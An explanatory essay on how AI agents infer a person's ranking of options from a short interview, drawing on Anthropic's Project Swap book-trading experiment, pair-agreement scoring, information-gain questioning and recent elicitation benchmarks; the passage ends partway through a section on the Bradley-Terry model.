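# Inferring a person's preference ranking from a short conversation, and checking it against the ranking the person states

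## Preferences, rankings and agents that act for people

Preference inference means using limited evidence about a person to predict how they would rank a set of options. Search engines, shops and recommendation systems have done this for decades using ratings, likes and clicks. The task is harder for AI systems that buy, trade and choose for people, because they may start with only a conversation and soon encounter options it didn't cover.

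Suppose a reader tells an AI system, over five minutes, that she loved two long historical novels, gave up on a bestseller about economics and wants something for a train journey. The system must then choose for her from ten books, none of which she has mentioned. In *Project Swap* (2026), employees of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, chatted with Claude for five minutes about their reading and sent AI agents to trade books for them. The employees also ranked ten books, and an agent's ranking matched its person's on 61% of pairs. Whether 61% is a lot depends on what a ranking contains and what blind guessing would have scored.

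### Options, preferences and rankings

The ten books form an option set, the fixed list of things that someone has to put in order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) calls this a set of alternatives and notes that most applications treat its members as mutually exclusive, so taking one book home means leaving the other nine. It defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "this person prefers X to Y". Because a preference is subjective, an agent can treat a book's general popularity as indirect evidence at best of what a particular person prefers. Preferences are also comparative, but people who talk about their reading often evaluate one thing at a time. For example, "I love crime fiction" doesn't compare two crime novels on the list, so whoever ranks them has to supply the comparison.

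A person may strictly prefer one of two options or be indifferent, meaning they value both equally. A strict ranking lists all the options from most to least preferred, with no ties. It assumes that the person can compare every pair (completeness) and that, if they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C (transitivity).

A strict ranking of n options shows which option the person prefers in each of the n(n−1)/2 possible pairs. Each option can be paired with n−1 others, but multiplying n by n−1 counts every pair twice, so the formula divides by two. Three options make 3 pairs, five make 10 and ten make 45. Ranking ten books therefore answers 45 questions of the form "this one or that one?"

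A ranking also restricts what a person can express. Someone who answers the 45 questions one at a time can produce about 35 trillion patterns of answers (2 multiplied by itself 45 times), and only 3,628,800 of them correspond to a ranking. All the others contain at least one cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Careful answers can also contain cycles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone comparing three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. The person prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball, and in each comparison finds the other two colours equally attractive. If that person is asked for a ranking, the cycle remains in their judgments but doesn't appear in the ranking.

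Ties cause a milder version of the same problem. A strict ranking doesn't allow them, so a person who likes two books equally still has to put one first, and an agent can only guess which. Suppose that for one reader the ten books form five tied pairs, and she breaks each tie on a whim. An agent that knew her tastes perfectly would get the other 40 pairs right and, on average, half of the five tied ones, or 42.5 pairs out of 45 (about 94%).

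A partial ranking leaves some pairs of options unranked, and often a complete ranking isn't needed. In the encyclopedia's example, a person choosing among five objects who knows that she prefers A to the rest has no reason to rank B, C, D and E. Some gaps would be filled in exactly one way if the person thought longer or learned more. Others could be filled in several ways, so it is undetermined how the person would order the options if pressed. A few are never filled, because the person cannot weigh the advantages of the two options against each other. An agent can infer a missing comparison only in the first case, because in the other two there is not yet a correct answer to infer.

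### Why an order leaves out strength

Economists often represent preferences with a utility function, which gives higher numbers to more preferred options. If only the ranking is known, the numbers show only the order, so 3, 2, 1 and 100, 99, 1 represent the same ranking of three books. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* gives the example of a person who prefers A to B and also prefers C to B. Those two preferences don't show which preference is stronger.

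A ranking doesn't show how strongly a person prefers one option to another, and an agent needs to know this when it has to take a risk. Suppose a reader ranks A over B over C, and her utilities here measure strength as well as order. Her agent can accept an offer of B, or hold out for an even chance of A or C. If her utilities for A, B and C are 10, 9 and 1, holding out is worth 5.5 on average and B is worth 9, so the agent should accept. If they are 10, 2 and 1, her ranking is the same and holding out is still worth 5.5, but B is worth only 2, so the agent should hold out.

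Researchers use gambles to measure how strongly a person prefers one option to another. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, showed how to build a scale of utilities from a person's preferences among gambles. A ranked list of ten books doesn't show how strongly the person prefers one book to another, so an agent could infer the list perfectly and still make bad trades for the person.

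### What people state and what they choose

A stated preference is one a person expresses in words, whether in a chat, a written instruction or a ranking. A revealed preference is one an observer infers from the person's choices. If she took X when she could have had Y, the observer concludes that she ranks X at least as high as Y. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, without reference to mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that economists have largely not adopted this definition, and it describes preferences as states of mind and choices as actions. People also have preferences among things they cannot choose between, such as which lottery prize to win, and an observer can learn these by asking.

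Stated preferences and past choices are both incomplete evidence of what a person wants. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, give the example of a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent may book an itinerary with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would have wanted to avoid but never ruled out. Past bookings might have helped, since someone who has repeatedly paid extra for short layovers has shown the preference without having to think of it. But Cruz, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues, in *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks*, call clicks and ratings lossy because they record what a user chose but not why. Someone who bought a cookbook may like cooking, or may have needed a present.

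In the book case, the evidence and the standard are both preferences the reader states. She talks about her tastes in general and later ranks ten particular titles. The agent has to infer the ranking from what she said about her tastes.

### From the interview to the deal

A language model, such as Claude, is a computer program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in response to text. An agent is a language model that can act. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes agents as models "autonomously using tools in a loop". The model writes a request to a tool, such as a web search or a marketplace's message board, receives the result as text, and continues from there. Philosophers also use "agent" for the human whose preferences are in question. A system prompt is text that the model receives before the exchange begins, containing standing instructions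 such as whom the agent represents, how much it may spend and what that person likes.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an earlier experiment with a marketplace for the belongings of 69 employees, Claude interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy and at what price. The answers shaped a custom system prompt for that person's agent, and the agents then bargained and closed deals without asking their people for approval. One agent bought its person a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The choice matched his taste in snowboards very well, but whether to buy it depended on a different preference, between a second snowboard and the money it cost.

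An experiment that checks how well an agent understands a person, and then lets the agent act, has five steps. The first is an interview. Anything the person leaves out is lost to the later steps, so a reader's strong dislike of novels in the present tense may go unrecorded if nobody asks about style. Second, the model infers a ranking of the ten books from the conversation, filling the gaps from its general knowledge of books and readers. Third, the person separately ranks the same ten books. This stated ranking is the standard, although a person's answers can shift from one occasion to the next. Fourth, the experimenter scores the inferred ranking against the stated one. Finally, the agent acts, quite possibly on options that were never among the ten.

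In ordinary use, the third and fourth steps don't happen. A person who delegates a choice to save effort is unlikely to also rank all the options, so the agent's action is usually the first sign of how good the inference was.

### Pair agreement

Pair agreement is the share of all pairs of options that two rankings put in the same order. Suppose the reader ranks three books A, B, C, from best to worst. An agent that ranks them A, C, B agrees with her on the two pairs that include A and disagrees about B and C, so the pair agreement is two out of three, or 67%. Three books allow only six orders:

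| Agent's ranking | A above B? | A above C? | B above C? | Pair agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | yes | yes | yes | 100% |
| A, C, B | yes | yes | no | 67% |
| B, A, C | no | yes | yes | 67% |
| B, C, A | no | no | yes | 33% |
| C, A, B | yes | no | no | 33% |
| C, B, A | no | no | no | 0% |

An agent that picked one of the six rankings at random would average 50%. The same holds for a list of any length, because every ranking has a reverse, and their two scores always add up to 100%. Scoring 0% would therefore take as much knowledge of the person as scoring 100%. Statisticians often rescale the measure so that random guessing averages zero, and call the result Kendall's tau. With ten books, random guessing gets 22.5 of the 45 pairs right on average, and a score of 61% means about 27 right.

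The measure gives every pair the same weight, so reversing two books that the reader finds almost equally appealing counts as much as putting her second choice above her favourite when she strongly prefers the favourite.

### How much of the order an agent needs

An agent that chooses one book for a reader only needs to identify her favourite. A random pick finds the favourite among ten books 10% of the time. Pair agreement is a poor guide to success at this task because the favourite appears in only 9 of the 45 pairs. An agent could rank the favourite first and the other nine books in exactly reverse order, and it would choose the right book with a pair agreement of only 20%. If it instead moved her least favourite book to the top and kept the rest in the right order, it would score 80% and choose the wrong book.

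Beating chance on pairs is a more modest goal, and it should be judged by the average over many people. Of all the possible orders of ten books, about 19% match a given person's ranking on at least 28 of the 45 pairs, or 62%. Reaching 62% for one person is therefore almost no evidence that an agent can infer preferences, but an average of 62% over a hundred people would be very hard to reach by luck. Even then, the agent may have learned little about any individual. If most readers would put the same novel near the top, an agent that ignored the interviews and ranked books by general appeal would also beat 50%.

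Recovering the whole order is much harder than either. Only one of the 3,628,800 possible orders is correct, and a high score does not identify it, because 649 orders agree with the reader's on at least 41 of the 45 pairs (91%). Aldridge (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Matching*, points out that traditional methods for matching pupils to schools require a complete list, so a family in a district with 50 schools must combine test scores, arts, class size, safety and location into a single order. That order settles 1,225 pairs. Aldridge proposes asking families how much they value each attribute and computing the value of each school from its ratings. An agent that filled in the full list for a family would have to be accurate well below the top, because the family may in effect end up choosing between its eighth and ninth schools.

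Trading lies somewhere in between. An agent that holds the reader's sixth choice and is offered her fourth needs to know only which of the two she prefers, and her favourite may never be offered. Since nobody knows beforehand which of the 45 comparisons will come up, average accuracy over all of them is a reasonable first measure of a trading agent, though it would be a much worse one for an agent that shops from a full catalogue.

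## Project Swap: ten books ranked after a five-minute chat

Anthropic published Project Swap on 24 September 2026 as a more controlled sequel to Project Deal. Project Deal was a marketplace in which each participant had a $100 budget, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. In Project Swap, participants traded only books. Employees in six Anthropic offices each brought one to give away, and the goal was for everyone to go home with a summer read they would enjoy.

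After each participant chatted about their reading, a Claude-powered agent represented them on an open trading floor, where it pitched, negotiated and made deals with other participants' agents.

The ten-book ranking test helps explain the results of the book trades. If someone goes home with a book they don't want, the agent may have misjudged their taste or bargained badly, or nobody may have brought anything suitable. The ranking involves no bargaining and doesn't depend on what other people brought, so it tests only how well the agent predicts its person's preferences.

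### How little an agent needs to know to score 61%

Anthropic calls the 61% pair agreement "surprisingly good for such a short conversation". That is about five more correct pairs than random guessing would give, and knowing one rough fact about a reader can be enough to achieve it.

Suppose the list contains five crime novels and five other books, and the agent has learned only that the reader likes crime. It puts the crime novels first and orders the books within each group at random. Of the 45 possible pairs, 25 contain one crime novel and one other book. If the reader prefers the crime novel in 70% of those, the agent gets 17.5 of them right on average. It also gets an average of 10 of the remaining 20 pairs right by chance, for a total of 27.5 out of 45, or 61%.

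How much that fact helps depends heavily on the list. If the reader likes crime enough to put all five crime novels first, the same agent averages 78%. If all ten books are crime novels, knowing that she likes crime doesn't help, and the agent is back at 50%. A score from one list of ten books is therefore a poor guide to how an agent would do on another, especially if the books on the second list are more alike.

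Some of the 61% could also come from the books' general appeal, whether to most readers or to people who work at technology companies. Having Claude rank the same ten books without seeing the chat could measure this. If that generic ranking scored 56%, the chat would account for only five of the eleven percentage points above chance. Another check is to give each agent a colleague's chat instead and see how far its score falls. An agent that did almost as well with the wrong person's chat would mostly be predicting the taste of Anthropic employees in general.

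The overall figure of 61% also doesn't show how much accuracy varies from person to person. Every agent might score close to 61%, in which case nobody should rely on theirs for a close decision. Or a third of the agents might score 83% while the rest do no better than chance. The people in that third could then delegate with reasonable confidence, but it would be hard to identify them. An agent's accuracy might depend on how much the person manages to say about their reading in five minutes.

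The participants and the subject probably both made the task easier than usual. Anthropic's employees probably have more practice than most people at telling a language model what they want. Published books are also widely reviewed and summarized, so Claude's training text probably contained a good deal about the titles it had to rank. An agent choosing among second-hand bicycles or local plumbers would have much less information about its options.

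### Why the market fell short

Anthropic found that the agents traded well. The market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about their participants, and much less because of how they traded.

These two causes are hard to tell apart from the outcome alone. Imagine a floor with three readers, each of whom would rather have either of the other two books than the one they brought:

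| Reader | First choice | Second choice | Result of a three-way deal | Result if Ana and Ben swap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | Ben's book | Chloe's book | first choice | first choice |
| Ben | Chloe's book | Ana's book | first choice | second choice |
| Chloe | Ana's book | Ben's book | first choice | keeps her own book |

In the best outcome, Ana takes Ben's book, Ben takes Chloe's and Chloe takes Ana's. The agents might miss it by trading badly, if Ana's and Ben's agents agree on a quick swap without looking for a three-way deal. They might also make the same swap while bargaining competently, if Ben's agent has wrongly inferred that he prefers Ana's book to Chloe's. Ana's agent would then be getting the book she wants, and Ben's would have no reason to look further.

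Rerunning the market with Ben's true ranking would distinguish between the two explanations. If the three-way deal then went through, the problem was missing information. A mistake about one person can also hurt someone else. Here, an error about one pair of books in Ben's ranking hurt Chloe more than it hurt Ben.

Better bargaining can't correct such errors. Suppose an agent can trade its person's book for either of two others. If it judges them as accurately as the agents judged the ten books in the ranking test, it will choose the one its person prefers 61% of the time. A more skilful negotiator is more likely to get the book it chooses, even when its person would prefer the other.

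The agent may also lack information that has nothing to do with taste. For example, it might know that its person loves a certain novelist and trade for one of that novelist's books, not knowing that she has already read it. The agent could prevent this by asking her, but not by modeling her taste in more detail.

### Running the same markets again

Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times, changing the models and the agents' instructions. A single run is weak evidence about either, because a language model can respond differently to the same situation and one early deal changes which books are left for everyone else. Over dozens of runs these chance effects tend to average out, and the remaining differences are more likely to reflect the model or the instructions.

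Re-running the same market with a different model also lets an experimenter compare the deals people got with the ones they might have got. In Project Deal, people whose agents ran on a weaker model got worse deals and didn't notice. Baronchelli (2026) explains in *Who governs the swarm?* that they had no way of seeing the alternative.

Anthropic found that how well an agent negotiated depended more on which model it used than on its instructions. This matters for people who delegate, because they can easily write their own instructions, but which model they have may depend on what they can afford. Telling an agent to bargain hard may help them less than using a better model.

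I would be wary of extending this to other markets, though.

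## What a short interview can draw out

Anthropic traced most of the shortfall in its book market to what the agents didn't know about the people they represented. An agent can learn only a limited amount from a five-minute conversation, and information theory provides a way to measure how much information it needs.

### Sorting ten books

Ten books have 3,628,800 possible orders, so a full ranking contains log₂ 3,628,800 ≈ 21.8 bits of information. A question of the form "this book or that one?" can at best halve the number of orders that remain possible, which gives one bit. An agent that wants to be certain of finding the full ranking must therefore be ready to ask 22 questions. If it chooses the comparisons well, 22 are always enough, because the remaining pairs follow by transitivity. Five minutes allows almost 14 seconds per comparison, so a reader who knew the ten books could give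 an agent her whole ranking in that time.

Even two comparisons can tell an agent a lot about a person's ranking. Suppose an agent that knows nothing about books or readers asks someone to choose between A and B, then between C and D, and she picks A and C. The agent puts A and C at the top of its ranking, B and D at the bottom, and the other six books in between at random. On average, it gets about 28 of the 45 pairs right, or 63%, slightly more than the agents in Project Swap got after a five-minute chat about books. Most of the gain comes from pairs she never compared, because if she prefers one book to another, she will also prefer it to a third book two times out of three.

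### Asking about tastes instead

Direct comparisons only work for a short list of existing items. Sorting 1,000 books would take at least 8,530 comparisons, or about 33 hours at 14 seconds each. The answers also don't carry over well to other books. A reader who prefers one novel to another has revealed little about a third book published next week, whereas "I give up on anything over 500 pages" applies to every long book.

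To use such a remark, an agent has to assume that the reader's opinion of an unseen book follows from features it shares with other books, such as length, genre or period. It also has to assume that she mentioned the features that matter most to her, and that it knows which books have them. If a long book is also a historical novel, and she loves historical novels, the agent has to guess whether length or genre matters more to her.

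General remarks are often ambiguous too. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, give the example of someone who says they enjoy tennis articles, who might follow professional tennis or might want to improve their own serve. People also state rules they don't keep. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu.

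### Choosing the next question

An interviewer with time for only a few questions should ask the ones it expects to reduce its uncertainty the most. It starts with a prior probability for each type of person it might be talking to. For every question it could ask, it predicts how likely each answer is and uses Bayes' rule to work out what it would believe after hearing that answer. A type becomes more probable if people of that type were especially likely to give the answer. The interviewer can then compare the questions by how much each would reduce its uncertainty on average.

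The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each type and the sum runs over all the types. The expected information gain of a question is the expected fall in entropy:

gain = H(before) − Σ P(answer) × H(after that answer)

Suppose an agent thinks its reader is equally likely to be one of four types, who like long historical novels, long science fiction, short crime novels or short essays. Its entropy is 2 bits. Here is what four questions would be worth:

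| Question | What the answer does | Expected entropy left | Expected gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Do you like long books?" | leaves two types either way | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| "Do you mostly read crime?" | "yes" leaves one type, "no" leaves three | 1.19 bits | 0.81 bits |
| "Do you like long books?", if one answer in ten is wrong | makes two types much likelier | 1.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| "What was the last book you loved?", if the answer always reveals the type | leaves one type | 0 bits | 2 bits |

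The crime question has a one-in-four chance of identifying the person's type. Otherwise the answer is "no", which leaves three types and log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of entropy, so the expected entropy left is 0.75 × 1.58 ≈ 1.19 bits. Errors also make questions less informative. When one answer in ten is wrong, the question about length loses almost half its value.

An agent can also gain information it has no use for. If the crime reader and the essay reader would put the ten books in the same order, telling them apart doesn't improve the ranking. An agent that already has the list should therefore measure its uncertainty about the ranking rather than about the type of reader.

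### Open questions, clarifying questions and choices

An open question can bring out several preferences at once, including some the interviewer would not have thought to ask about. But the reader has to think of something to say, and the model has to infer from her answer how she would rank books she didn't mention. A clarifying question narrows down something she has already said, such as whether "tennis" means tournaments or technique. It is quick to answer, but it helps only if the ambiguity affects the ranking.

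A reader's choice between two books gives the agent at most one bit of information. Choosing makes her compare them, which she doesn't have to do to say "I love crime fiction", and her answer needs little interpretation if both books are on the list to be ranked. But the agent doesn't know why she chose, so it learns less about other books than it could if she gave a reason.

In the published version of their study, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) tested three kinds of question, none of which was a choice between two options. They gave 388 participants five minutes each. In most groups, GPT-4 interviewed the participants using open questions, yes/no questions or examples it made up for them to judge, such as an article on yoga and mental health. Participants and GPT-4 then separately judged the same new cases: 16 articles the participant might want to read, 28 situations in which someone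 steals a loaf of bread, and 54 email addresses that might or might not be valid.

All three kinds of question improved GPT-4's predictions over no interview for the articles and the moral cases. For the email addresses, only the invented examples produced a statistically significant improvement. With 20 to 30 people in each group, the study is too small to show which kind of question is best in general.

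Interviews can only help where people differ. In the 2023 version, Li and colleagues found that the average test question had an entropy of 0.77 bits across participants, out of a maximum of 1, which corresponds to a split of roughly 77 to 23. An agent that skipped the interview and always predicted the majority answer would therefore have been right at most about 77% of the time, so an interview could still improve its predictions a fair amount.

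The order of the questions matters too. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025) had a language model play a user with the preference "I avoid spicy foods" who asks for restaurants in Mumbai. GPT-4o-mini asked about cuisine, formality and then dietary restrictions, so it found the preference with its third question. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, learned that the user liked Indian food, then asked about regions of India, dishes from Maharashtra and local festivals before reaching dietary restrictions with its fifth question. Each of its questions followed naturally from the last answer, which makes for good conversation but can be a poor way to find a preference.

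### Teaching a model what to ask

Several groups have trained models to ask better questions. An early attempt, *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024), had one model question another that was playing a person, then retrained the questioner on the questions that made a good final response more likely. After two rounds, its responses were preferred to the original model's on 72% of tasks.

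In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) built their training data from profiles of people's taste in films, which a language model had written from real rating histories. Another model sorted each profile's entries from general to specific and wrote questions that would bring them out. The researchers then deleted the entries one question at a time, starting with the most specific, until the profile was empty. Each deletion produced a training example, made up of the incomplete profile and the question to ask next. In reverse order, the questions run from genre and period to directors, and then to details such as humour and special effects.

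The researchers trained Gemma 7B, a small open model, on these examples and let it ask up to ten questions of a simulated user that could see the full profile. They compared the questions and answers with the original profile using ROUGE and BLEU, two measures of shared wording that run from 0 to 1. Training raised the ROUGE score from 0.40 to 0.68 and the BLEU score from 0.28 to 0.49.

That is a large improvement in finding out what a profile contains, but shared wording does not reliably predict choices. "Likes war films, dislikes musicals" and "likes musicals, dislikes war films" use the same words but would lead to opposite recommendations. The score also depended on which model simulated the user. A general-purpose Gemini model failed to find answers that were in the profile more often than the model the researchers had trained for the job.

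Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the expected information gain calculation directly in *Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models*. Their users wanted different kinds of answers to a problem. Each problem came with 20 to 30 possible preferences, such as for reassurance, brevity or technical detail, but a typical user cared about only two to four.

Their system, Pep, learns from the complete profiles of other users which preferences tend to go together. It summarizes a new user in a few hidden variables, which play the same role as the four types of reader above. It then chooses questions by their expected information gain or, on some datasets, picks the preference whose prediction is least certain. Someone who worries about the safety of a medicine probably also wants reassurance, so one answer improves the predictions about preferences that no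 question covers. After five questions, Pep predicts the whole profile and GPT-4.1 writes a response to suit it.

GPT-4.1 also graded the responses. On the scale below, 0 is the grade for a response written without any information about the user, and 100 is the grade for one written with the user's full profile:

| Method | Questions | Medical | Mathematics | Social | Common sense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
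| Llama 3.1 8B, instructed to ask informative questions | 5 | 22 | 29 | 31 | 18 |
| The same model, trained by reinforcement learning | 5 | 71 | 76 | 71 | 55 |
| Average preferences of other users | 0 | 73 | 74 | 82 | 72 |
| Pep | 5 | 77 | 80 | 87 | 78 |

Bose and colleagues report that Pep averaged 80.8, compared with 68.5 for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for a good final result. On the mathematics problems, the model trained with reinforcement learning asked every user the same questions, regardless of their answers.

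I find the third row more informative. Assuming each user was average, without asking anything, scored about 75.5, so Pep's five questions added only about five points. Little of that gain came from how Pep chose its questions. Pep closed 24% of the gap between the population average and a perfect profile, and a version that asked random questions closed 21%. Knowing which preferences go together mattered much more, and without it the answers improved the score very slowly.

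If the same holds for books, much of Project Swap's margin over chance could reflect the books' general appeal. Asking can also lead to a response that suits the user worse than a generic one. Bose and colleagues cite an evaluation in which this happened in 29% of attempts to draw out a user's preferences.

### When the person is simulated

All of these results except those from Li and colleagues' experiment come from simulated users. Simulations are inexpensive and the experimenter knows the right answer, but similar-sounding studies can test quite different things.

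Tsaknakis and colleagues gave each simulated user one to three preferences, and let each of four assistants ask up to ten questions before it had to satisfy all the preferences. When users had three preferences, all four assistants succeeded about 90% of the time on medical questions but only 20% to 50% of the time on shopping. The assistants were small models that are now well out of date, so the differences between subjects are more informative than the scores.

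The test was also lenient in that an assistant could succeed with a lucky response before it had found out every preference. The assistant wrote a full response after every question, and the conversation ended in success as soon as one response satisfied the judge.

Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, studied a sales conversation rather than an interview. They gave a buying agent one of six customer descriptions, such as a graduate student on a tight budget or a consultant who travels a lot, and had it discuss headphones with a selling agent. A separate model then read the conversation and estimated the most the customer would pay. The researchers had assigned each description a maximum price between $50 and $500, which the buying agent never saw.

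The estimates rose by $1.00 on average for every $1.00 rise in the assigned limit, but by only $0.21 when the buying agent instead had a dollar budget and an instruction to keep it secret. A description of a person's life can thus reveal more to a seller than a secret budget does, because the description affects everything the agent asks about.

These studies differ in who draws the conclusion, and from what:

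| Study | Evidence | Who draws the conclusion | What it has to recover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Montazeralghaem and colleagues | questions and answers about films | nobody, since the answers themselves are the result | a written profile |
| Bose and colleagues | answers about a fixed list of preferences | a statistical model | the user's full set of preferences |
| Tsaknakis and colleagues | the assistant's own conversation with the user | the assistant | one to three written preferences |
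| Alavi and Nozari | a conversation between two agents | a model that took no part in it | the most the customer would pay |

None of them asks for a ranking of particular items. They also have an advantage over any interview with a real person, because the simulated user's preference already exists as a short piece of text. The simulated user can repeat that text almost word for word, as the one in Mumbai did when it was finally asked the right question. A real reader has to work out why she abandoned a novel three years ago, and may get the reason wrong.

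The simulated user in Mumbai also said it liked Italian and Chinese food and wanted a mix of fine dining and casual places. These details weren't part of its assigned preference, so they didn't count towards the score. With a real person, any such remark might matter, and the agent would have to decide how much.

In Alavi and Nozari's experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 played both the buyer and the seller, and also made the estimates. The researchers decided that the travelling consultant would pay $200, and the near-perfect result shows that Claude's assumptions about such a consultant matched theirs. Real consultants differ in how much they will spend on headphones, so a general description can't reveal what a particular consultant would pay.

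How well a model can simulate people also depends on the subject. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 play people with invented biographies and found that it imitated participants well on articles and email addresses, but not on moral questions.

### CoShop: people who don't know the answer yet

Newer tests make the simulated person harder to deal with. Some shoppers in *AcCoRD* (2026) want something that no product offers, and settle for something else only after the agent has failed to find it. In *EComAgentBench* (2026), part of what a shopper needs is in the request and part is in a saved profile, and the agent has to ask about the rest.

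These shoppers still know what they want, an assumption that *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) also drops. Someone buying a first pair of hiking boots may never have heard of lug depth, which affects what terrain the boots can handle, so asking her how deep the lugs should be doesn't help the agent. She can state some preferences, such as her budget, as soon as an agent asks. She can form others only after seeing examples, and still others only after an explanation.

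The CoShop benchmark has 100 simulated shoppers each for clothes, films and books, based on the records of real customers. Each shopper has a target, which is the last item the customer bought or rated at least four stars out of five. At first the shopper is aware of only a few of the preferences that would identify the target. For book shoppers, this is about 4 out of 88 on average. The agent gets up to five turns of conversation, searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The shopper then picks one, using only the preferences they have become aware of, and the agent succeeds if they pick the target.

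| Model | Clothes | Films | Books |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42% | 46% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% |

No agent scored above 56%, and the best score on books was 20%. These scores aren't comparable with getting 61% of pairs right, because guessing would get half of them right but would almost never find the right book among 39,050. Identifying one book in that catalogue takes about 15 bits of information, so even 20% is far above chance.

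The agents were good at searching. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given all of the shopper's preferences at the start, it found the target 94.3% of the time, compared with 27.6% after a conversation. GPT-5.2 scored 57.0% when shoppers could answer any question about their preferences, and 27.7% when some preferences required an example or an explanation.

In the transcripts, the agents asked many questions and showed examples, but none volunteered explanations of technical features. GPT-5.2 used a fifth of its questions to confirm something shoppers had already made clear, and it ended 37% of its conversations after two turns. When Saracay and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions of its examples with complete ones, its average success rate rose from 36% to 46%. Telling people more about the options can therefore help as much as asking them more questions.

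The scores for books are probably lower than they would be with real readers. Saracay and colleagues used purchase histories to decide which preferences each shopper could state unprompted. For all 100 book shoppers, this method classed the author's name as a feature that needs an explanation. A CoShop reader therefore can't say which novelists she likes when an agent asks, although most real readers could do so in seconds. The software that matched questions to features was also right only 74% of the time, so the agent probably gained nothing from some sensible questions.

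The researchers tested the underlying idea on 25 participants. They asked each one about ten features of a sweater and let them request examples or an explanation if they weren't sure what they wanted. Every participant did so at least once. They then stated a preference 85% of the time after requesting examples and 75% of the time after requesting an explanation. These results fit the theory that people construct some preferences on the spot, but they don't show that the new preferences would last or rule out that participants were just being polite.

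### Talking to a machine

People may also answer differently depending on who is asking. A reader might tell a human interviewer that she loves literary fiction but admit to a chatbot that she mostly reads thrillers. Or she might give the chatbot shorter answers because she doesn't expect it to be interested. The Irish Times' *Would you tell an AI interviewer what you really think?* (2026) raises this possibility for surveys.

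Li and colleagues have some indirect evidence. After the interviews, participants who had talked to GPT-4 gave similar answers to the test questions as participants who had only written down their preferences, so talking to a model didn't seem to change what people later said they wanted. But the comparison didn't include a human interviewer, and it concerned people's later judgments rather than their candour during the interview.

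Anthropic (2025) had Claude interview 1,250 professionals about their use of AI for 10 to 15 minutes each. Of these, 65% described AI's main role as helping them with tasks, and 35% said it mostly did tasks for them. In a separate analysis of users' actual conversations with Claude, it helped with 47% of tasks and did 49% for the user. People may have described their habits inaccurately, but the two analyses also covered different users, and the first counted people while the second counted tasks. Even if the descriptions were inaccurate, a human interviewer might have heard the same ones.

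An experiment on books could test whether it matters if the interviewer is a human or an AI. Researchers would randomly assign readers to one or the other, with the same list of questions, and then have all of them rank the same ten books in private. The same model would predict these rankings from both sets of transcripts. If its predictions were more accurate for one group, the choice of interviewer would have made a difference.

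## How a model turns a conversation into a ranking

Once the interview ends, the agent has a transcript and a list of ten books, and the reader may not have mentioned any of them. A language model can get from the transcript to a ranking by four routes:

| Route | What the model does | Answers needed for ten books | Result | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole list | orders all ten books at once | 1 | a ranking | the order of the books in the prompt can affect the answer |
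| Pairs | picks the book the reader would prefer from each pair | 45, or 90 with each pair in both orders | wins and losses, which a formula turns into a ranking | the picks can contradict each other |
| Scores | gives each book a rating or a price on its own | 10 | ten numbers to sort | the scale can shift from book to book |
| Features | sets weights or writes rules for features such as length and genre | 1 set of weights or rules | a description of the reader's taste that also covers new books | one wrong weight or rule affects every book |

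### Ordering the whole list at once

The model receives the transcript and the ten titles in one prompt and lists the titles in order of predicted preference. It can compare each book with all the others, and *JointRank* (2025) reports that such "listwise" methods are typically the most accurate, although they get worse as the list grows. Most research on these methods concerns search engines, where a model orders documents by relevance to a query. The procedure is the same with a transcript in place of the query, but a stranger's taste is probably harder to judge than a document's relevance.

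According to *ListK* (2026), general-purpose language models tend to return items in roughly the order they received them. An agent can reduce this bias by shuffling the list several times, asking for a ranking each time and combining the results. *Precise Zero-Shot Pointwise Ranking with LLMs through Post-Aggregated Global Context Information* (2025) reports that a method of this kind makes rankings more accurate. Shuffling doesn't correct mistakes the model makes regardless of order, such as overestimating how much this reader would enjoy a famous novel.

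### Judging one pair at a time

The model can instead read the transcript and two titles, and pick the book the reader would prefer. Once it has judged all 45 pairs, the simplest way to rank the books is to count how many pairs each one won, which is known as Copeland's method. A sorting algorithm could rank them using only 22 answers from the model. But it would infer the order of the other pairs from those answers, so one mistake could put a book several places too low.

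Position matters here too, because a model may favour whichever book the prompt names first. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a study of models that compare pieces of text, found this bias to be a major cause of contradictory judgements. For stronger models, asking about every pair in both orders reduced the contradictions more than choosing the order at random.

The Bradley-Terry model is a more informative way to combine the judgements. It gives each option i a utility uᵢ and turns the difference between two utilities into a probability:

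P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uᵢ − uⱼ)))

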